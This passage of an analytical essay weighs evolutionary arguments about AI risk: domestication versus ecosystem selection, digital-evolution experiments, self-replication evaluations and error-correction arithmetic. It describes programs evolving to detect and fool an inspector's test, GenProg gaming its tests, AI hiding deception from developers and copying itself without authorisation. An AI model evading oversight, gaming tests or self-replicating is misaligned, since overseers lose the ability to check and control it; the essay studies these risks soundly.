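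The length of a round matters just as much. With the weaker inspection, rule-benders that begin as 1 percent of the population take about 520 rounds to become half of it. That is more than five centuries if each round is an annual product release, and about three weeks if the agents copy themselves every hour. We can infer from the two premises which way competition might push, but not any of these numbers.

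### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and a population can meet them while evolving in a way that barely resembles evolution in the wild. Their objection uses a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places populations in an abstract "Darwinian space" whose dimensions measure how closely they resemble the standard cases of evolution.

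Populations differ in how accurately their members copy themselves and in whether those members have specialised reproductive parts, as animals have egg and sperm cells. They also differ in whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and in whether members succeed because of their own features or by accident. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they spread without mutating.

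Boudry and Friederich also class the growth of cells inside an animal as marginal, since the cells divide but their survival does not depend on differences in fitness. This matters for substrate-needs convergence because if a self-sustaining AI could keep the survival of its own parts from depending on such differences, those parts would evolve very little.

The paper then compares AI development with the standard cases along several further dimensions:

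| Dimension | More Darwinian | Less Darwinian | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Deliberate design | Largely design, with some trial and error |
| Size of changes | Small steps | Large leaps | Often complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many unrelated sources | Extensive borrowing between developers |
| Selection | Blind | Foresighted | Mostly by developers, buyers and regulators |

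According to Boudry and Friederich, borrowing between lineages makes natural selection a poorer explanation of what happens. But borrowing can also speed up change because, as *Evolution is dumb and slow right* points out, artificial life could send code across the planet within seconds.

For Boudry and Friederich, the last row of the table matters most. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them as fully as evolution in the wild does. Hendrycks uses this broad sense of natural selection to show that it applies to AI. But the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, which nobody breeds. Boudry and Friederich object that the argument switches between two meanings of "natural selection."

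They think domestication is a better comparison. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and starts controlling its own reproduction again. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The dogs still competed to reproduce, but aggression made them less likely to succeed. Developers now decide which AI systems to train, release and discard, so a system that showed signs of selfishness would usually be at a disadvantage.

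Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People also breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction. The danger would then come from what the army wanted.

Competition between breeders might still push them toward dangerous systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite economic competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at the airline Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to pay for safety, because their own lives are at risk. Someone who buys an AI system may get most of the benefit while strangers bear most of the risk, as happens with pollution. The paper acknowledges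 that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers understand it poorly.

Poor understanding alone does not make selection blind. Breeders knew nothing about DNA for thousands of years, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but they still chose which plants to grow. Deception is a more serious difficulty, because an AI that understood how developers choose between systems could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good answer to a claim about evolution, but it is less reassuring about AI because, as they accept, a system could become deceptive in some other way.

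### If people lose control of the breeding

A self-sustaining AI cannot stay domesticated for long, because it makes its own parts without people. Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would take over even then. They argue that an AI capable of redesigning itself could choose its own improvements, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection.

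This is where they disagree most directly with substrate-needs convergence, and it is one of the least developed parts of their paper. Landry and Ellen argue that the AI could not track everything its parts did, and that selection would act on whatever it missed. Their argument does not assume that the AI would choose to let selection run.

*The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance in the work of Charles Darwin* explains that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, which changes a breed without anyone intending it. Darwin thought that natural selection inevitably continued inside the environment that people had made. A shepherd who breeds only for wool, for example, also ends up with sheep that can survive the local winters, so controlling reproduction rarely means controlling every trait.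 But the sheep still grow the wool the shepherd wanted, whereas substrate-needs convergence requires unchosen traits to override the chosen ones.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up this debate in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, concerns systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They warn in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, that such systems may soon emerge. The systems need not be as intelligent as humans to be dangerous, just as a virus can be dangerous without being intelligent.

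This paper introduced the distinction between breeder selection, in which people are the breeders, and ecosystem selection. It argues from decades of experiments with evolving programs that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

Engineers can also build what one AI system learned into the next, whereas animals are mostly not born with what their parents learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and *Instrumental succession* compares the pre-training of language models to it, because patterns in how people communicate become part of the model. This kind of inheritance makes change much faster and gives more influence to whoever directs the learning.

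The paper proposes restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. These proposals assume that people can still control how AI reproduces if they act in time. But the paper criticises the comparison with domestication as too reassuring. Breeders select cows for milk and crops for size, traits that have little effect on whether people can control them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, people will probably select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which could erode their control.

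Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program acts only on a chessboard. An agent that writes software and uses other computers has many more ways to evade human supervision.

The *PNAS* paper also objects that nobody controls the whole process. Once developers publish a model, anyone can copy and modify it, and later users may select for virality, offensive capability or the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares this with medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for their own purposes, and argues that their varied aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same direction. Bad people can breed bad AI, but this is still breeding rather than blind selection. That is a fair point about the source of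 the harm, although the distinction might not matter to someone facing an AI built to evade filters.

Trying to contain AI can make matters worse. The *PNAS* paper argues that imperfect control of evolving AI would favour systems that evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the earlier model, catching 5 percent of rule-benders in each round was enough to eliminate them. But if inspectors catch only 1 percent of a version that is harder to spot, its relative fitness is about 1.03. That version then spreads, helped by the fact that inspection has removed its closest competitors.

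Boudry accepts this and thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security companies, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. The comparison with parasites does not help much against substrate-needs convergence, because a parasite needs its host and a self-sustaining AI would not need people. In a footnote, Boudry mentions a closer precedent, the extinction of several species of large animals by humans. He sets it aside because those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have AI on their side.

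A reader of the essay pointed out that feral dogs are still shaped by their ancestors' breeding, so they remain friendlier to people than wolves and other wild animals are. Feral AI might similarly keep much of its early training. Advocates of substrate-needs convergence would reply that several centuries of selection could remove the effects of that training. Whether it would again depends on how strong the selection is.

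The exchange continued in *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that dog breeders also judged by appearances. But a hidden fault in a popular model exists in every copy, so it can affect far more people than a fault in one dog.

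They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive, because deceiving people doesn't affect a deployed model's future spread. This seems to conflict with the earlier essay, which says that developers retrain models when they catch them deceiving. If developers select against the deception they notice, the deception they miss has a better chance of surviving into the next model.

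Boudry said AI had been totally domesticated throughout its history. Müller and colleagues cite systems that copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it could allow an ecosystem to begin. They want regulation now, on the precautionary principle that Ellen also invokes. Boudry thinks the principle leaves out what people lose by giving up a technology, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

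Regulators would need to know where to draw the line between breeding and an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking for five properties: whether the system can create new instances of itself; whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions; whether it can modify them; whether rewards, markets or attempts at removal favour some versions over others; and whether it can act on the outside world, for example through cloud computers or robots. A self-sustaining AI would have nearly all of these properties by definition. Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of each system's lineage.

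### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

In the arguments so far, people and AI are separate populations, and one might displace the other. But evolution sometimes joins separate populations. Complex cells arose when two kinds of microbe combined, and the cells in an animal's body descend from cells that once lived alone. Biologists call this a transition in individuality. Once the partners can reproduce only together, a variant that spreads by ruining its partner also destroys its own chance of reproducing, so selection is less likely to favor conflict between them.

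*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways in which something similar might happen with humans and AI. In the first, long-lasting AI systems that do not reproduce influence which humans have children. Humans and AI would then affect each other's development without forming a new individual. In the second, AI systems reproduce independently and become partners of humans, as in a symbiosis, which would require ways to police conflicts between them.

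Rainey considers the third route the most promising. Each child would receive an AI derived from the ones the parents had used, an idea that originated in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Families would then pass on human and machine traits together, and selection could act on the combination. Companies might begin to reproduce in a similar way if they stored their routines in AI systems and copied those systems into new firms.

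*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises a division of labour that Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg have also imagined, in which people would provide reproduction and energy and AI would handle information. Hochberg does not consider such a change necessarily threatening, but Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

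A merger would avoid the outcome that substrate-needs convergence predicts only if the machines continued to need people. A self-sustaining AI could reproduce without them, so nothing in how it reproduces would stop selection from favouring machines that dropped their human partners. People would have to establish the partnership before machines became self-sufficient and find a way to maintain it afterwards.

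Rainey also offers evidence on whether the parts of a single system can evolve. Most cancers die with their host, but a few have become contagious in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, and have survived for many generations. Each began inside one animal and became a separate population. But in experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited their group sometimes ended up helping it to reproduce.

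### Where substrate-needs convergence differs

A critic once told Ellen that substrate-needs convergence was much like Hendrycks's argument, with the added claim that AI systems would come to reshape the environment to suit silicon. Ellen thinks Hendrycks is roughly right but misses the underlying dynamics, namely selection on all of a system's parts and the constant needs of its hardware. On this view, selfish agents would be only one result of those dynamics.

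| Argument | What competes | Main danger | Can control of reproduction prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | Rival AI systems | Deception and power-seeking | Perhaps, alongside other safeguards |
| Evolvable AI | AI lineages in an open environment | Selfish replication | Yes, if people act early enough |
| Domestication | AI systems under human selection, unless they go feral | Loss of control over breeding | Yes, and it largely does so now |
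| Human–AI individual | Combinations of people and AI | Human subordination | It could shape the partnership |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Variants within one system or many | An environment that suits only machines | No, not over the long term |

The difference is clearest in a scenario that Hendrycks describes but considers very unlikely. A laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI, makes it reliably benevolent, and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. Hendrycks considers this a good outcome because there is no competition to reward selfishness. According to substrate-needs convergence, it would still end in extinction if OpenMind's systems became self-sustaining, since their parts would continue to vary, wear out and need replacing. Conversely, if ruthless agents competed on computers that people build and maintain, Hendrycks's argument would apply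 but substrate-needs convergence would not.

Hendrycks comes closer to Ellen when discussing conflict inside a system. Gut bacteria help people digest food, but they can multiply and cause illness after antibiotics kill their competitors. An AI that delegates work to other AIs could have similar trouble with its subordinates. As a remedy, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of AI systems that would stop any one of them from seizing power. It would fail if one member became stronger than all the others combined, or if the members conspired against people. According to substrate-needs convergence, the alliance would have a further problem because its own parts would also be under selection.

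Controlling reproduction is also a much larger task in Ellen's argument. To prevent AI agents from evolving in the wild, regulators have to track things they can identify, such as models, their modified versions and the computers that run them. To stop substrate-needs convergence, a controller would have to restrain every variant that affects what the factories build next, including variants nobody has recognised. People might manage the first task but fail at the second, unless the factories copied their parts so exactly that few variants arose.

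## What experiments with evolving programs and today's AI systems show

Nobody has built a self-sustaining AI, so nobody can observe whether selection would act on its parts. The nearest evidence comes from programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, which researchers have studied since about 1990. More recently, governments and AI companies have begun to measure how well AI systems can copy themselves.

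### Parasites in a computer's memory

Thomas Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a simulated computer that Ray, a biologist, created in 1990. Small programs in Tierra compete for processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and for memory, which serves as living space. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself, and the memory had room for about 60,000 instructions. Copies sometimes contained mistakes, and the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray set no target for the programs.

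*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers in the field, recounts that Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting it first. Some programs lost their copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy. Programs that resisted the parasites spread next, followed by parasites that could get around the resistance. Then came hyper-parasites, which took processor time from the parasites and drove them extinct. Later programs could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and cheats invaded those groups.

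Tierra supports steps 3 and 4 of Petillo's chain. Growth-oriented programs appeared and selection favoured them, although Ray had planned for neither parasites nor cheats. But his programs had no purpose apart from copying, so selection had no original goal to displace.

Ray also designed Tierra to make evolution easy. Ray calls ordinary machine code "brittle" because almost any random change stops a program from working. Ray therefore invented a language with only 32 instructions, in which programs find pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. Ray wrote that computer viruses copy themselves but don't evolve, and that the code of real machines might not support much evolution.

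### Experimenters who tried to hold evolution back

Avida, a later system, also starts with a hand-written program that copies itself, but it gives extra processor time to programs that perform calculations. In one experiment, the hardest and most rewarded calculation was checking whether two numbers were equal. All the populations had the same starting program and the same rewards, but only about half had evolved programs that could do this by the end of the experiment, and the solutions used anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions. This result is a reason not to assume that a constant pressure always leads to the same outcome, though advocates of substrate-needs convergence could reply that centuries would allow much more time.

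Another Avida experiment bears more directly on the dispute over control. Computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study mutation without letting the programs get faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise.

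Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. Randomizing the inputs helped, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

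Simple programs with no foresight twice got past an intelligent inspector, which supports the advocates' argument. But Ofria eventually stopped them by measuring the right thing, without having to predict every trick. He had advantages that a self-sustaining AI would lack. His inspection software was outside the population, where no mutation could affect it, and a failed attempt lost him only some time. In a self-sustaining AI, the inspecting machines would wear out and need replacing like the other machines.

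Lehman and colleagues describe other experiments in which selection limited further evolution. Researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results, but the populations stopped mutating altogether. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages that mutated less did better in the short run, even though the population lost its ability to adapt. Selection among an AI's parts might likewise favour more exact copying, which would leave less variation for later selection to act on.

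An experiment with a system called Aevol is relevant to whether safeguards would survive. Its simulated organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. When the researchers increased this penalty, most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated this stage. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that removed a secretion gene was likely to damage the organism's metabolism too.

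In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen predicts that selection will remove any error-correcting system that people build into a self-sustaining AI, because such a system would make the AI less able to reproduce. Most of the Aevol populations fit this prediction. The exceptions suggest that a safeguard might last if machines could not work without it, though engineers would have to make that dependence survive centuries of redesign.

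These stories do not show how often evolution gets around an experimenter's plans, because the survey left out experiments that went as planned. Its organisers asked for surprising cases and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that can copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs could arise without one to start from. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters each. In every round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair, ran the result as a program and separated the two halves. A program could overwrite itself or its partner as it ran. Nothing scored the programs, and none entered or left the soup.

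Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. When the researchers added one working self-copier at the start of these short runs, copiers took over in 22 percent of them. Even a program that copies itself well can disappear by chance while it is rare, as one would expect from Kimura's formula.

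The results also depended on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, where a single character can copy itself, self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the team managed to write in SUBLEQ was 60 characters long, which may be too long to arise by chance. Yet when the researchers put a self-copier into the SUBLEQ soup, its copies often took over quickly.

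A self-sustaining AI would be more like the soup with a self-copier already in it, because its factories would copy parts from the start. Critics therefore can't rely much on how hard it is for copying to begin in some programming languages. They have a better case if they focus on how copies spread.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers separates these two stages. In the original experiment, the team could detect self-copiers only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a new test that identifies them directly, and compared the soup with simply generating strings at random:

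| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all characters equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half of the characters instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful character made common | 94,000 |

The 2024 paper concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves. The new results show that they arise by chance at least as easily if the mixture of characters is right. But self-copiers can spread through the soup only if programs interact.

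Knierim and colleagues then restricted how programs could combine. If an interaction joined pieces of code in a way that exceeded a set level of complexity, the system cancelled it and restored both programs. Under this rule, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over the soup. However, the system enforced the rule perfectly, and no program could change it.

### From closed worlds to physical machines

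In all these experiments, a program can write copies of itself into shared memory without anything else approving or assembling them, and selection arises easily. But none of the experiments tests a physical system that controls its own copying, which is the case that matters for substrate-needs convergence. A program in Tierra can copy itself in a few hundred steps, whereas a robot arm cannot copy itself without mines, factories and many other machines, and a controller could intervene at any of those stages.

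Ellen similarly warns, in a footnote to *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, that an evolutionary algorithm running in a closed virtual world works differently from evolution in the open physical world, because the physical world is far more complex and gives selection more to act on. If Ellen is right, Tierra may understate what evolution could do to a self-sustaining AI. But the warning also means that advocates cannot treat Tierra as a small-scale demonstration of their argument.

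The best evidence for Ellen's view of physical evolution is an experiment in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the chip did this perfectly. But according to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse. The circuit apparently depended on subtle electromagnetic effects that a human designer would probably not have considered.

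This is good evidence that selection can use physical effects that nobody has modelled, as Ellen claims, but not that those effects would turn a system away from its purpose, because Thompson chose the task and the chip performed it. Such a circuit would also spread badly, because it would no longer work if a factory copied its configuration onto other chips or used it in a hotter building.

### AI systems that rewrite code

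Ray thought that the evolution of ordinary code would be limited because random changes nearly always break it. Language models reduce this problem because they can make changes that are far more likely to work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces a series of systems that use language models this way, starting with one that used a model trained on code to produce the mutations.

The best known of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will be an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with practical tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and edit software. It selects some as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system adds promising new agents to the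 archive and discards the others.

The agents can change their own code but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which the researchers fixed in advance. This is breeder selection, so an agent cannot gain a place in the archive by copying itself there.

Later systems give the AI a larger role. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of each clade (an agent and its descendants). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a 2026 system called Hyperagents, which also allows changes to the procedure that produces the modifications. This affects how new variants arise, but people still supply the tasks used to judge whether a variant is an improvement. Even if an AI took over that judgment, it would be acting as the breeder. Ecosystem selection would begin only if agents could spread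 without passing the breeder's tests.

People who direct selection can still get results they don't want. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. When researchers used it to fix a sorting program, they checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In another experiment, one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to it and its competitors.

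An AI that tested its own upgrades could make similar mistakes, perhaps for years. But a bad test favours whatever passes it, which could as easily be an empty list as an expanding factory. Cases like GenProg are therefore better evidence that selection can produce results its designers didn't intend than that it would favour what the hardware needs.

### How well AI systems copy themselves

Evaluators of today's AI use "self-replication" to mean copying software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent putting a complete working copy of itself on other computers without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the software that runs the model.

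The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government published in December 2025, gives results for 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping their access. The institute judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

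These tests cover separate skills, so a failure is more informative than a pass. A model that fails the individual tasks probably cannot replicate, but the AI Security Institute does not claim that a model that passes them all could complete the whole process.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported tests of the complete self-replication process. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could complete it in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Reuters also reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which need less powerful hardware, struggled to complete the process. Anthropic nevertheless said that small models might be only months away from being able to replicate on internet-connected consumer devices such as smart ovens and television boxes,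 according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

These results make it more plausible that AI systems could form an evolving population on computers people own. Selection needs variation as well as copying, and agents that can rewrite their own code could supply that variation. The two abilities together are therefore more worrying than either alone.

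Such a population would still not be a self-sustaining AI, because every copy would stop when its chip failed or somebody cut the power.

### The distance to a machine that makes its own parts

In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen lists infrastructure a self-sustaining AI would need, including mines, refineries, cleanrooms, power stations and data centres. Machines already do much of the work there, but people still do essential jobs at every stage.

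| Stage | Work that machines can already do | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines | Planning, blasting and repairing equipment |
| Refining | Computers regulate furnaces and chemical plants | Maintenance, inspection and dealing with accidents |
| Chip fabrication | Robots carry silicon wafers between automated tools | Installing and repairing the tools, and tracing defects |
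| Data centres | Software moves work away from failed computers | Construction, wiring and replacing equipment |
| Power | Software helps to balance supply and demand | Building power stations and repairing lines |

Chip fabrication shows how far the requirement extends. Refineries turn quartz into extremely pure silicon, other plants grow it into crystals and slice them into wafers, and a fabrication plant builds circuits on the wafers in hundreds of steps. The fabrication plant needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit patterns. The most advanced of these machines contain around 100,000 parts. A self-sustaining AI would have to make the chips, replacements for those parts, and replacements for the machines that make the parts.

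Self-replication tests don't measure whether a model could maintain or build the hardware it runs on. A model could score 100 percent on all of them and still be unable to replace a cooling pump. Lehman and colleagues noted in 2018 that engineers had not yet built robots that could reproduce themselves robustly, and every chip supply chain today depends on human workers.

Better robots and more capable AI could close the gap in stages. Ellen argues that making physical systems work without people takes a great deal of trial and error, which human workers would do first and then gradually hand over to machines. Ellen therefore rejects the idea that an AI would reach full autonomy through a single breakthrough in intelligence. If Ellen is right, people should be able to see the change coming, but they would have no obvious point at which to stop.

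### Whether full autonomy would be worth the cost

*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* reports Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never want to remove the last people from the supply chain, because full automation would be expensive and financially risky, and because people are adaptable.

Adaptability here includes looking after oneself as well as coping with surprises. People feed themselves, recover from minor injuries and find what they need outside work, without the company organising any of it. A robot depends on its owner for power, repairs and spare parts.

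Krawczuk therefore expects companies to keep people wherever work requires flexibility, while using AI to weaken their bargaining power. Companies would use software to monitor and direct workers and to reduce the skill their jobs require. They would also use AI to mass-produce cheaper imitations of existing goods and services. This prediction is bleak for workers, but substrate-needs convergence would not apply to such a system because it would still depend on poorly paid technicians.

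Landry predicts that the price of human labour will fall toward zero. This could strengthen Krawczuk's objection for a time, because companies save less by replacing people when wages are lower. But wages cannot stay below what people need to live on. If machines became cheaper than that and could repair one another, the advantage of employing people would disappear. Krawczuk's objection therefore depends on how far the cost of automation falls, and AI could reduce that cost by designing better robots and factories.

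The objection also assumes that profit decides what people build. A government might pay for a fully automated supply chain so that its weapons factories could keep running in a war or an epidemic, even if human workers would be cheaper. Others might want one for a base on the Moon, where keeping people alive is very expensive. Krawczuk gives a good reason to doubt that ordinary competition would lead companies all the way to self-sustaining AI, but a single sufficiently rich builder with a different motive could still create it.

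## Whether exact copying and error correction would stop evolution

The makers of a self-sustaining AI could try to stop its parts from evolving by making every copy exact. Selection cannot favor one copy of a program over another if all the copies are identical. Living things copy themselves too inaccurately for this, but computers come close. A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* pointed out that computers already copy software perfectly a vast number of times a day, and doubted that cosmic rays or the replacement of old hardware would ever make the software evolve.

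Linda Linsefors, who helps organise the research programme AI Safety Camp, discussed substrate-needs convergence with several people and concluded that the main crux is how well a system can correct its errors. Landry reached a similar crux in a discussion with the researcher Anders Sandberg, but they ran out of time to address it.

### The arithmetic of redundant copies

Suppose a program takes up a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day. Without correction, about a million bits flip every day.

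Suppose the system keeps three copies. At the end of each day it compares them and sets every bit to the value that at least two copies share. An error survives only if the same bit flips in two of the three copies. There are three pairs, so the chance is about 3 × 10^−12 per bit, or about three errors a day in the whole program. With five copies, the same bit has to flip in three of them. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance falls to 10 × 10^−18, or 10^−17. That is 0.00001 errors a day in the whole program, or one every 274 years.

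The table extends the calculation to more copies and to a system that runs the program on a billion machines, each with its own set of copies.

| Copies | Daily errors in one program | Daily errors across a billion machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10^15 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 billion |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^−11 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^−16 | 0.00000013 |

A larger system has more places for errors, but every two extra copies cut the error rate by a factor of nearly 300,000, so adding copies can easily offset the effect of growth. Most errors that escape correction would also do nothing or break the program, and selection would favor only the few that help a copy spread.

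The system does have to keep repairing its copies. If it compared the five copies once a year instead of once a day, damage would build up between checks, and a single program would have nearly 500 errors a year.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Keeping five full copies is wasteful if the system only needs to detect damage. It can instead use a checksum, a short number calculated from a block of data. The simplest kind adds the data up, so that 4, 7 and 2 give 13. If the 7 turns into an 8, the total no longer matches, and the system fetches a clean copy. Addition misses some errors, such as one number rising while another falls by the same amount, so real checksums use more elaborate arithmetic. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 4 billion cases.

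In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that noise sets no lower limit on the error rate. Every noisy channel has a capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Below that rate, a designer can make the chance of error as small as they like, though never zero, by using a suitable code with long enough blocks of data. Storage is also a channel, because it carries information from the present to the future. When one bit in a million flips, the capacity is about 99.998 percent. In principle, then, slightly more than 0.002 percent of extra storage would be enough, though practical codes need more. Keeping five copies instead of one takes 400 percent extra.

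Shannon assumed that the equipment for encoding and decoding works perfectly. In a self-sustaining AI, that equipment would wear out like everything else. Remmelt Ellen argues that an error checker would have to stay perfectly accurate for thousands of years, and that it would need its own checker, which would need another, and so on.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this problem in the 1950s. His design carries each signal on a bundle of wires rather than one, and the signal's value is whatever most of the wires carry. Simple voting components take the wires three at a time and pass on the majority value. Some voters fail, but the resulting errors are scattered across the bundle, and the next layer of voters corrects most of them. No component has to be perfect, and the design has no final checker that would itself need checking. With three-way voters, the method can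 work only if each voter fails less than one time in six. Below that limit, wider bundles make the whole machine more reliable.

So random faults do not require Ellen's endless series of checkers. But voting would not catch faults in the design, because all the voters would share them.

### When copies fail together

All these results assume that errors are independent, meaning that damage to one copy makes damage to the others no more likely. Suppose some common cause also has a one-in-10^15 chance each day of flipping a given bit in every copy at once. The trillion-bit program would then suffer 0.001 errors a day from this cause alone. That is 100 times the rate calculated for five copies, and adding more copies would not reduce it.

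A single fault might affect every copy, for example if a faulty update went to all of them or the repair program had a bug. Engineers can use different hardware, different sites and separately written software, but this helps less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

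Ellen has objected that Shannon's proof covers a single channel, whereas signals can leak out of a physical machine and back into it by many routes. The number of routes matters less than this suggests, because a majority vote among copies restores a flipped bit whether a cosmic ray, heat or a stray current flipped it. Five copies would even withstand an enemy who chose which bits to corrupt, if the enemy could reach only two copies. Leaks become dangerous if they let one cause reach most of the copies. Selection could make this more likely, because a variant that spread between copies faster than the system repaired them would become the majority, and the vote would then preserve it.

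### Eigen's error threshold

Manfred Eigen, a chemist who studied the origin of life, worked out in 1971 how accurately self-copying molecules must copy themselves to preserve the information they carry. Suppose a sequence has *L* letters, and the chance of miscopying each letter is *u*. A copy is then free of mistakes with a probability of about *e*^(−*uL*). If the best sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its average rival, it persists only when

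σ*e*^(−*uL*) > 1, or equivalently *uL* < ln σ.

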